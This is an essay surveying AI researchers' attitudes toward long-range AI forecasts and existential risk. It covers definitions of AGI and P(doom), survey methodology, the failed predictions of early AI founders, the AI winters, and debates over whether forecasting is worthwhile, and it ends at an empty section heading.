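# Attitudes of AI Researchers Toward Long-Range Forecasts and Existential Risk

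## What counts as a long-range forecast and as existential risk

Researchers have worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, and outsiders have long wanted them to say how far AI will advance and whether it could endanger humanity as a whole. For decades most researchers avoided the first question, and many dismissed the second as speculation.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer writes about the "intelligence explosion" in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). He recalls a stranger asking him at a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California, when he thought it would happen. He and the other academics there were averse to such talk, an aversion he traces to the AI winters, periods when the field lost funding and reputation after failing to keep its promises.

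### Forecasts

A long-range forecast is a claim about what AI will do, or do to society, ten or more years ahead. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) made a typical one, forecasting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. He reasoned mainly from hardware. He estimated the brain's processing power at between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, took the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 at 1.5 × 10^12, and assumed that speed would keep doubling every 12 or 18 months. The low estimate was about six doublings away and the high one about sixteen, so he expected machines to match the brain between 2004 and 2008 on the low estimate, and by 2015 or 2024 on the high one. He thought the software could come from copying how the brain learns. Unlike many forecasts, his gives a date and names a capability, but no one can show that it is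 wrong until about 2034.

The long wait for results is a large part of the trouble with long-range forecasts. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, while someone who forecasts AI thirty years ahead may get one result in a career. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), a RAND study, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

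They also separate three events that people often confuse: a capability first exists in a laboratory, companies build it into widely used products, and it begins to have measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI.

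### AGI, superintelligence and self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Forecasters disagree about where exactly the line runs, and those who draw it in different places are predicting different things. In its 2018 charter OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, defined AGI by paid work: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". (Its 2026 principles dwell less on a future AGI and more on the present, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).)

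*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI by cognitive ability, requiring "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage, adapts human intelligence tests to each, and gives each a tenth of the total score. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage would score 90% and fall short of AGI. It might still outperform people at most paid work, and so meet OpenAI's definition.

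The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts first ran in 2016 and has repeated since, sets a higher bar. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports survey answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents have to judge feasibility, not adoption, and ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Another question asks about the full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans.

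The abbreviation HLMI can be confusing because an older survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom used it for an easier standard than Grace and colleagues did, namely machines that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Sarma and colleagues mistakenly quote this older definition when they discuss the survey by Grace and colleagues.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Bostrom includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent. His definition also excludes companies and the scientific community. Each can do things that no individual can, but neither is a single intellect, and you can't have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. He leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious.

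In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, which then do the same. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion", a phrase now used for a very fast form of the process. It is harder to say where the process begins. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group on the subject at an event of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, and the group soon realised that it had to agree on what the term meant. If the term covers AI speeding up some steps while people do the others, the process seems to have started already. If people only supply hardware and approve proposals, they may end up approving proposals they no longer understand.

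Conitzer also ran a small experiment in which he asked an AI, as an ordinary user, to train a language model from scratch. It did so from a single prompt, then tested various improvements at his request. The new model was far weaker than the AI that trained it, so this was not self-improvement, but he was surprised at how little he had to do.

### Existential risk and P(doom)

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's future. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) classifies risks by their severity and their scope, meaning how many people and generations they affect. Existential risks are those that would kill people, or permanently and drastically lower their quality of life, across all or almost all future generations. Bostrom divides them into four classes, one of which is extinction. In the other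 three, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in an irreparably flawed form, or reaches it with good prospects and then ruins them. Since humanity will die out eventually, *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, treats extinction as an existential catastrophe only if it is premature.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a widespread risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, and existential only if humanity could never regain its full potential. AI-written malware that crippled a country's banks would not be existential, because the damage would not be permanent. Bostrom explains why permanence matters with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that going from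 99% dead to everyone dead was much worse than going from peace to 99% dead, because it also takes away all the history that might have followed.

For AI in particular, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. Disempowerment could happen without a sudden disaster if people handed one decision after another to machines that do the job better, lived comfortably, and eventually found they had no realistic way of taking the decisions back.

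A survey respondent's answer will depend on whether they include that outcome and on what they mean by "humanity". Bostrom uses the word for Earth-originating intelligent life, not the biological species, while *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) deliberately limits its scope to humanity and human civilisation. On Bostrom's usage, someone content for machine descendants to inherit the Earth could argue that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be an existential catastrophe.

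P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It began as online shorthand and became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. A P(doom) of 10% is a degree of belief, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. The number alone also doesn't show whether it is conditional on something else, such as AGI being built. Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to AGI arriving this century and a 10% probability to catastrophe if it does. Ignoring harm from weaker systems, their P(doom) for the century is 5%, though in conversation they may well say "10%".

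Very small probability estimates require a different caution, which Bostrom takes from work on the fallibility of risk analysis. Suppose an analysis puts the probability of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the analysis has a fatal flaw, in which case the probability is one in a thousand. The possible flaw then contributes 1/100 × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate.

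People who agree on a number may still have different events in mind. When Conitzer's working group listed conditions for going ahead with self-improving AI, the suggestions ranged from fixing cyber vulnerabilities to making sure that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that some members imagined a stronger version of today's software, some imagined AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in terms people can follow, and some imagined AI whose conception of the world is beyond human understanding.

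### Four things people call an attitude

A researcher's attitude toward long-range forecasts and existential risk can mean what they believe, what they will say in public, how they rank the subject among other concerns, or what they do about it. Writers often treat these as the same thing. Suppose a researcher named Anna Lind builds software that reads medical scans. She privately thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century. She has never said so in public, because it is not her field and her colleagues would find it odd. Her main worry about AI is bias, because she has seen such software do worse on some groups of patients than on others and she knows how to help. She has not changed her work because of her 5% estimate.

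Lind's answers to an anonymous questionnaire about probabilities would place her among the researchers who take the risk seriously. A historian reading open letters and interviews would find no sign of concern. A pollster who asked her to rank her worries would conclude that she cares about present harms, and a reader of her publications would assume that she had never thought about catastrophe. Each method would measure something real. Whether a 5% chance of losing everything *ought* to have changed her work is a fair question, but it concerns ethics rather than her beliefs.

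A researcher's actions can also suggest a higher estimate of the risk than the researcher holds. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand may sign a public warning because the stakes are so high, and another may take a job in AI safety because the technical problems are interesting. Conitzer has noticed a milder version of Lind's case among real colleagues. Some of them say, when asked, that they expect machines to overtake people at all mental work before long, yet they seem to live just as they did before.

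### Who the researchers are, and how to read their answers

"AI researcher" covers several populations. The large surveys mostly go to conference authors. Grace and colleagues approached people who had published in the previous year at five leading conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 took part. These researchers know current methods first-hand, but they can publish a paper on machine translation without thinking about extinction. Half of the participants had spent five years or less in their area of AI.

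Fellows of a learned society, such as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, are senior people chosen for past achievement. They are few, and many of them remember the disappointments of earlier decades. Safety specialists have usually thought hardest about catastrophe, though many entered the field because they already feared one. Staff of AI companies see systems before the public does, but their salaries, shares and confidentiality agreements may bias what they say in either direction. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents' expertise in AI research is not expertise in forecasting, and the same caution applies to the other groups.

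The terms "median" and "mean" come up constantly. Suppose five people put their P(doom) at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 84%. The median, the middle answer when they are sorted, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by the number of people, is 20%, mostly because of the one answer of 84%.

The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. A low rate distorts the results only if the people who answer differ from those who don't. This distortion is called a selection effect. For example, a survey might invite 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are worried about AI and 800 are not. If 30% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others reply, the sample contains 60 worried researchers and 80 unworried ones. The response rate is 14%, and worried researchers make up 43% of the sample although they are only 20% of those invited. The distortion can also favour enthusiasts. Sarma and colleagues mention that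 expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential.

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording of a question. To detect it, Grace and colleagues randomly split their respondents into two halves. They asked one half how likely AI was to reach a milestone by certain fixed years, and the other half in what year the probability of reaching it would hit certain fixed levels. Because the assignment was random, a consistent gap between the two halves' answers suggests that the wording caused it.

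### Where AI stood in December 2026

Old forecasts can be judged against what AI systems could do by late 2026. They could write software, solve hard mathematical problems, use tools, work coherently over long periods and produce research papers from scratch, though the prose was often poor. They could also come up with their own research ideas, and Conitzer saw an example in mechanism design, a branch of economic theory. He found it very hard to name a concrete task that AI researchers would still confidently consider out of reach in the near future, and after a number of hacking incidents he regarded the danger to cybersecurity as undeniable. AI was already speeding up AI development, and several companies were pursuing full recursive self-improvement, but there was less direct evidence that a system could design and build a much more capable successor by itself. Any forecast that machines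 would not produce original mathematics before 2030 was already wrong. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense did not yet exist, but his 1998 forecast had about seven years left.

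## The record of early AI predictions and their failures

### What the founders predicted

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave a banquet talk to American operations researchers, which he and Allen Newell published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. He added that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

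The chess forecast is the easiest to score. Its deadline was 1967, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. No computer had found an important new theorem by 1967 either. The forecasts about music and psychology are too loose to score with any confidence. Simon did warn his audience that the evidence was thin, admitting that successful programs of this kind were "still very few" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). He could point to one that proved theorems in logic, one that told two printed characters apart, and several that could play rudimentary chess.

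Simon's other famous forecast is that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". It is usually dated to 1965, but Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found it in a text from 1960, which moves the deadline to 1980. In the same passage Simon wrote that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face services, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI. This seems too generous, because comparative advantage is about who does which job most profitably, and people can have it even when machines are able to do every job. Simon's claim about what machines would be technically able to do was still wrong by a wide margin.

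Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that forecast failed in the 1990s.

Minsky's most quoted prediction, that "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years, may not be his. The journalist Brad Darrach attributed it to him in *Life* magazine in November 1970. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal, which Muehlhauser was still hoping to find in 2016. Darrach was not a careful reporter. He called Alan Turing "Ronald", and he wrote that a Stanford robot could roam the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later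 recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981. The 1970 prediction should be left out of the count, though Minsky's 1967 statement is good evidence of overconfidence.

I. J. Good, the statistician who coined the phrase "intelligence explosion", is a clearer case of someone revising a date. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted the explosion itself for 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 date.

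### Sceptics at the time

Other scientists at the time didn't believe these forecasts. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was nearly three million times as fast as a 704. He also offered to bet that the machine could eventually read handwriting faster than people. John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, answered, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable function. He expected remarkable advances in some kinds of programming within ten or twenty years, but little from simulated nerve nets in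 that time.

The most substantial early critique came from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for RAND. Dreyfus found that early success had been followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Newell and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, but the translations were still not good. Herbert Gelernter, who had built a program that proved geometry theorems, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Machines did not do so in that time. One reviewer had praised Gelernter's program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to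 Pappus, around 300 AD.

Dreyfus also proposed a reason why progress stopped. Whether a chess piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead, who has the initiative and much else, and some of those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A human player defines "danger" only as precisely as the next move requires. Dreyfus argued that a program must either fix a crude definition in advance or get stuck in circular definitions. He thought the same problem arose wherever meaning depends on context, as it does in ordinary language.

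Muehlhauser expected to find the paper weak but judged it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s and impressive in hindsight. Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's, disagreed. His reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, on the Daily Papert site, accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none existed. On chess, Papert's complaint has held up. Dreyfus classed chess and Go among the activities that digital computers could handle only to a small extent, and wrote that "the boundary is near". Deep Blue was a digital computer that relied heavily on fast search. Dreyfus was right that the ten-year forecasts would fail, but his own long-range forecast that the limit was close also failed.

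### The Lighthill report and the winters

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician who did not work on AI, to survey the field. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from specialists. Lighthill found respectable, if disappointing, progress in industrial automation and in computer models of the nervous system. He was far harsher about the work meant to join the two, which he called "building robots" and which included general problem solving. He concluded that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

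Lighthill's main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. Suppose a chess player has 30 legal moves each turn. Looking four moves ahead, counting both sides, means examining 30^4, or 810,000, lines of play. Looking eight moves ahead means examining about 656 billion. A computer a thousand times faster could look only two moves further ahead in the same time. Lighthill observed that programs got round this only where people had supplied a great deal of knowledge about the particular problem.

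Lighthill also held the field's forecasts against it. In 1972, respected scientists wrote to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to compare such claims with the results of earlier ones. But he wrote that the published predictions had gone further than most people in the field expected, and that their failure had embarrassed the majority.

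He then made his own 25-year forecast, in which AI would split up, each part would join the field where its results were useful, and general-purpose work would lose prestige and money. He refused to consider anything beyond 2000. He was right that general-purpose AI would not arrive in the 20th century, but wrong about handwriting recognition, which he described as "completely out of reach". By the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

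Money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, and confidence took almost a decade to return, according to *Brain boxes*, by the Royal Society archivist Jon Bushell (2025). Reckless forecasts were only one cause of the cuts. Edinburgh, the main centre, wanted an expensive American computer, and its senior researchers had fallen out over administration and access to machines. One of them, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, sided with Lighthill against his own department's director. In *What is science for?*, the historian Jon Agar (2020) found that the council had steered Lighthill's supposedly independent report from the start, and that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, pointed out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field.

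Historians disagree about when the first AI winter began and how severe it was. The United States stopped funding machine translation after a critical official review in 1966. A law that pushed the American military's research agency toward projects with a military use also hurt basic AI research, regardless of what anyone had predicted. Yet the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, in his history of the field, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" because promising applications kept total funding up.

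Much of AI's promise in the 1980s lay in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. One that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Older researchers were nervous. In 1984, near the height of the boom, Drew McDermott moderated a panel held by what is now the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He described a fear that inflated expectations would "eventually result in disaster", and urged colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent an "AI Winter", a phrase that came from within the field.

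The market for Lisp machines, the specialised computers on which many expert systems ran, collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations had become good enough and cost less. Many expert systems were also expensive to maintain and failed on cases their designers had not foreseen. Companies closed or left the business over the next few years. But the promises behind this AI winter were mostly about products that firms could buy within a year or two. Muehlhauser found little sign that the hype of the early 1980s was about human-level AI, and the collection of forecasts he used contained only three individual predictions of it published between 1971 and 1992. Researchers who later cited the AI winters as a reason to avoid talking about the distant future were relying partly on the failure of short-term commercial promises.

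### Counting the predictions

Judging forecasters in general takes more than a few famous quotations. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range. The dates varied enormously, and experts' dates were commonly fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions that the paper labels "expert", 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones. The two groups looked almost identical, and both resembled 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing.

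AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the comparison between experts and others rested on a spreadsheet mistake. The database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala used a column that recorded how each forecaster had reached the date, in which "expert authority" meant roughly that the forecast relied on an expert's judgement without further argument. Several people, including Good, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error.

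Armstrong then grouped the predictions by the forecasters' occupations. Among people working specifically toward AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. He called the data "incredibly sparse", but still saw a tendency in the first three groups to favour that range. This gives some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, though less for other AI researchers than for the first two groups. Another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, found little support, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

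Resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence against a forecast than it seems. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every forecast that it would arrive by a certain date was either wrong or still open. The failures show that the early dates were too early, but they can't show how accurate the later ones are. The median date in the original database was 2030, so about half of its forecasts are still open.

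AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned version with 65 predictions, with duplicates and survey averages removed. All six predictions made before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, which is the median for the whole dataset. If each had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, the probability of all six falling below it would be (1/2)^6, or about 1.6%. The field's founders were therefore probably more optimistic than their successors, but six predictions are very few to judge a generation of scientists by.

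### What published predictions leave out

Muehlhauser asked whether that generation as a whole was overconfident. He read several histories of AI, looked up many of the original predictions in context, and tried to imagine what he would have believed at the time. He concluded that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. The vast majority of early AI papers gave no view on how soon human-level AI would come. Sceptics may have had less reason to write about the question. In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 colleagues, and only about a quarter expected human-level machines within twenty years.

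Muehlhauser did the review informally for a funder that was deciding how seriously to take AI risk. He guessed that with under 15 hours of reading, and mostly optimists to talk to, he might well have believed Simon and Minsky, but that with more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. No one can test this guess, and he made it knowing how the predictions had turned out. His finding about silence doesn't depend on the guess, though, and it agrees with what Lighthill heard from people in the field.

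The record also depends on who collects the predictions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, commissioned the database. About 70% of the predictions in the version Muehlhauser used came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people questioned by a single interviewer in 2011 and 2012. A search that started among machine-learning researchers might have found quite different predictions.

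People who volunteer a date in public may also differ from colleagues who give one only when asked. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates and the rest roughly agreed, with a typical difference of around a decade. AI researchers' median date was 2051 in public statements and 2062 in the interviews of 2011 and 2012. Such a gap would be expected if people with surprising views are keener to publish them, though the categories are rough and the samples small.

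Recording a forecast in a database can lose information even when the quotation is correct. If a researcher thinks AI has a 20% chance of arriving within thirty years and a 50% chance within a century, the database may list a single date or omit the forecast. Converting forecasts to dates can also create apparent disagreement. Under Armstrong's method, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could become dates fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

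### When experts were too cautious

In the familiar failed predictions, the machine came late or not at all. Go is the best-known case in which it came early. A Go player often has more than 200 legal moves, so the combinatorial explosion is much worse than in chess, and for decades programs were weak. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told *Wired* magazine that it might take ten years for a computer to beat a top professional without a head start, though he added that he did not like to make predictions. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

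AlphaGo still searched through possible moves, but it used neural networks to pick promising ones and to judge positions. Dreyfus had said that Go required "global intuition" as well as counting out moves, and the networks did the job he had assigned to intuition. They also fit Shannon's description of a machine whose single components have no simple function. Coulom knew the existing programs as well as anyone, but he could not have known how much better this approach would work, and his ten-year forecast was off by eight years. It was one person's cautious guess, not a survey.

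Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind" from progress by "insight". People can often estimate how long a large amount of ordinary work will take, such as making a video game. They are much worse at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when such a problem will be solved, and in 2012 the two could say only that its age was a hint that a solution was not close.

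A single set of forecasts can be too early for some milestones and too late for others. In 2016 AI researchers estimated when various milestones would become feasible, and Levermore (2023) compared their answers with what had happened since. He judged that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the experts predicted, and game playing and robotics more slowly. He still gave the experts slight credit for predicting which areas would advance fastest. Adding twenty years to every expert forecast would have improved Simon's chess forecast but made Coulom's worse.

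### Whether to stop forecasting

The failure of early AI forecasts is not, by itself, a strong reason for researchers to stop making them. The best argument for stopping is that researchers are unlikely to be good at it. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts tend to judge badly when a task is unique and feedback is slow or absent, as it is in AI forecasting. An expert's title may also lead the public to trust a date that deserves no trust.

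That is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the possibility that AI will arrive soon, because "not for a hundred years" is also a long-range forecast, and the person who makes it gets no more feedback than Simon did. If experts can't tell when something will happen, the natural response is to give a wide range of dates, though a very wide range is less useful. McCarthy's "five to 500 years", as a newspaper quoted him in 1977, was almost impossible to prove wrong, but it gave a government very little to plan with.

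The historical record also doesn't prove that long-range forecasting can't work. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to measure the accuracy of past forecasting exercises that looked at least ten years ahead, but could learn little from them. Many forecasts were too vague to score, and even for precise ones it could be hard to find out what had happened. Simon's chess forecast is unusually easy to score. If the founders of AI had attached probabilities to their dates and defined their terms, later researchers could have learned more from their predictions.

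Some decisions also require a view of the future. Lighthill declared anything after 2000 too uncertain to influence funding, which in practice gave no weight to research that might take thirty years to produce results. Sarma and colleagues suggest treating AGI forecasts as military planners treat possible wars. Planners look for cases that are plausible, serious and in need of preparation, and they work out responses without first agreeing on how likely each war is. Using forecasts this way requires less foresight than Simon claimed to have in 1957, but someone must still judge which futures are plausible, and in 1970 few people would have included an AI winter.

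## The reasons researchers give for not predicting

AI researchers have often explained in essays and talks why they avoid long-range forecasts, and others have argued back. In his 2026 paper on self-improving AI, Conitzer writes that the AI winters taught academics to prefer rigorous results to predictions about the future. He had explained this more fully in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). That paper describes a talk that Bostrom gave that year at an AI conference in Phoenix, Arizona, after publishing *Superintelligence*. No speaker in recent memory had been as controversial. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. Others called for open-mindedness without endorsing his ideas, and Conitzer assumed that most shrugged and went back to work.

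This kind of testimony is limited because people are often wrong about their own motives, let alone their colleagues', and researchers who write essays on the subject may not resemble those who showed little interest in it. Conitzer, though, had some sympathy with both camps. He held a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, but doubted that human-level AI would come soon.

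### Lost credibility

In Conitzer's account, researchers who wanted other scientists' respect learned to be careful after AI's early promises failed. Many who worked on machine learning no longer wanted to be called "AI researchers". Others chose narrower problems, such as scheduling the Hubble Space Telescope's observations, partly because these seemed to be real obstacles and solving them was useful. By 2016, the prevailing attitude was that researchers must avoid anything that looked like hype or lay outside science.

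This attitude is sensible toward promises but fits warnings less well. A researcher who promises a translation machine in five years and fails to deliver has spent other people's money on it, whereas one who warns of a danger in thirty years is asking for some attention and perhaps some research. The public usually loses less if the danger never comes. But a warning about superintelligence also implies that AI will become enormously powerful, so colleagues who remembered the AI winters may have heard it as another boast about the field.

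The winters are also only part of the field's history. Most AI researchers dismissed the work that led to deep learning, the neural-network method behind AlphaGo, until the few who persisted with it got impressive results. Conitzer thinks that AI used to work less well than researchers hoped, especially on messy real-world problems, but that some approaches have recently worked much better than they expected. Someone who learned only from the winters would have been too cautious about the last ten years.

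### No data and no test

On a panel after Bostrom's talk, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, drew supportive laughs by pointing out that the talk contained no data. He quickly acknowledged that the lack of data was inherent in the problem. Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. Conitzer thought that accurate predictions through the end of the century were probably beyond human ability. The same number of years before 2016, Alan Turing had not yet published his 1936 paper, which laid the theoretical foundation of computer science.

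The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) made a more detailed case against AI forecasts in a blog essay, a version of which appeared in MIT Technology Review as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. One of the seven errors he lists is treating future technology as magic. If Isaac Newton were shown an iPhone, he would see it glow without fire and play church music, but he would have no idea of its limits. He might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold, and might not guess that it needed recharging. Brooks thinks people who imagine superintelligence are in the same position, so they can give it any power they like and nobody can refute them.

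Another error is to assume that exponential growth will continue. A $400 iPod held 10 gigabytes in 2003, and capacity doubled every year to reach 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Growth had stopped because customers could already carry all their music. Brooks also saw no law that would make AI improve at a steady rate. Deep learning had taken thirty years to succeed, and nobody had predicted its success.

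He also warned against judging a machine's general competence from one performance. A person who can say that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that nobody can eat one, but the image-labelling programs of 2017 labelled such photos without any of this knowledge.

These are good reasons to distrust particular forecasts, including Bostrom's from 1998, which relied on computer speeds doubling on schedule. They don't support Brooks's view that AGI was "far, far further away" than many other commentators said. If nobody foresaw deep learning, nobody could know that the next such advance was far off. AI has already passed one of the tests he used. He wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student after one month of a first programming class. Nine years later, an AI trained a small language model from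 scratch for Conitzer after a single request.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that experts could not predict when AGI would arrive but thought they should act anyway. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argues that not seeing how to do something feels much the same two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before. He adds that people outside the leading project know even less than its members, so their sense that AGI is far away is weak evidence.

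Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell tell a similar story in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, called the prospect of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

The stories show that a great expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not how often this happens, because the people who tell them pick cases in which the sceptic was wrong. Simon's forecasts, which were too optimistic, would be an equally good example for the other side.

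Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel on which most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One named a robot that could put away clean dishes without breaking them, and the other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between 50 and 60%, and a new system soon reached about 70%. Yudkowsky concluded that the panelists were confident without having a model of future progress, since anyone who knows what AI will be unable to do in ten years should easily be able to say what it will be unable to do in two.

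This is one man's account of one panel, and his question was harder than it looks. He asked where the limit of AI lay, but a person can be sure that something is far beyond a limit without knowing where the limit is. A parent may be certain that a child won't run a four-minute mile next year without knowing how fast the child will run. The panel's silence is therefore better evidence against precise forecasts than against its belief that AGI was not close.

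### Careers and embarrassment

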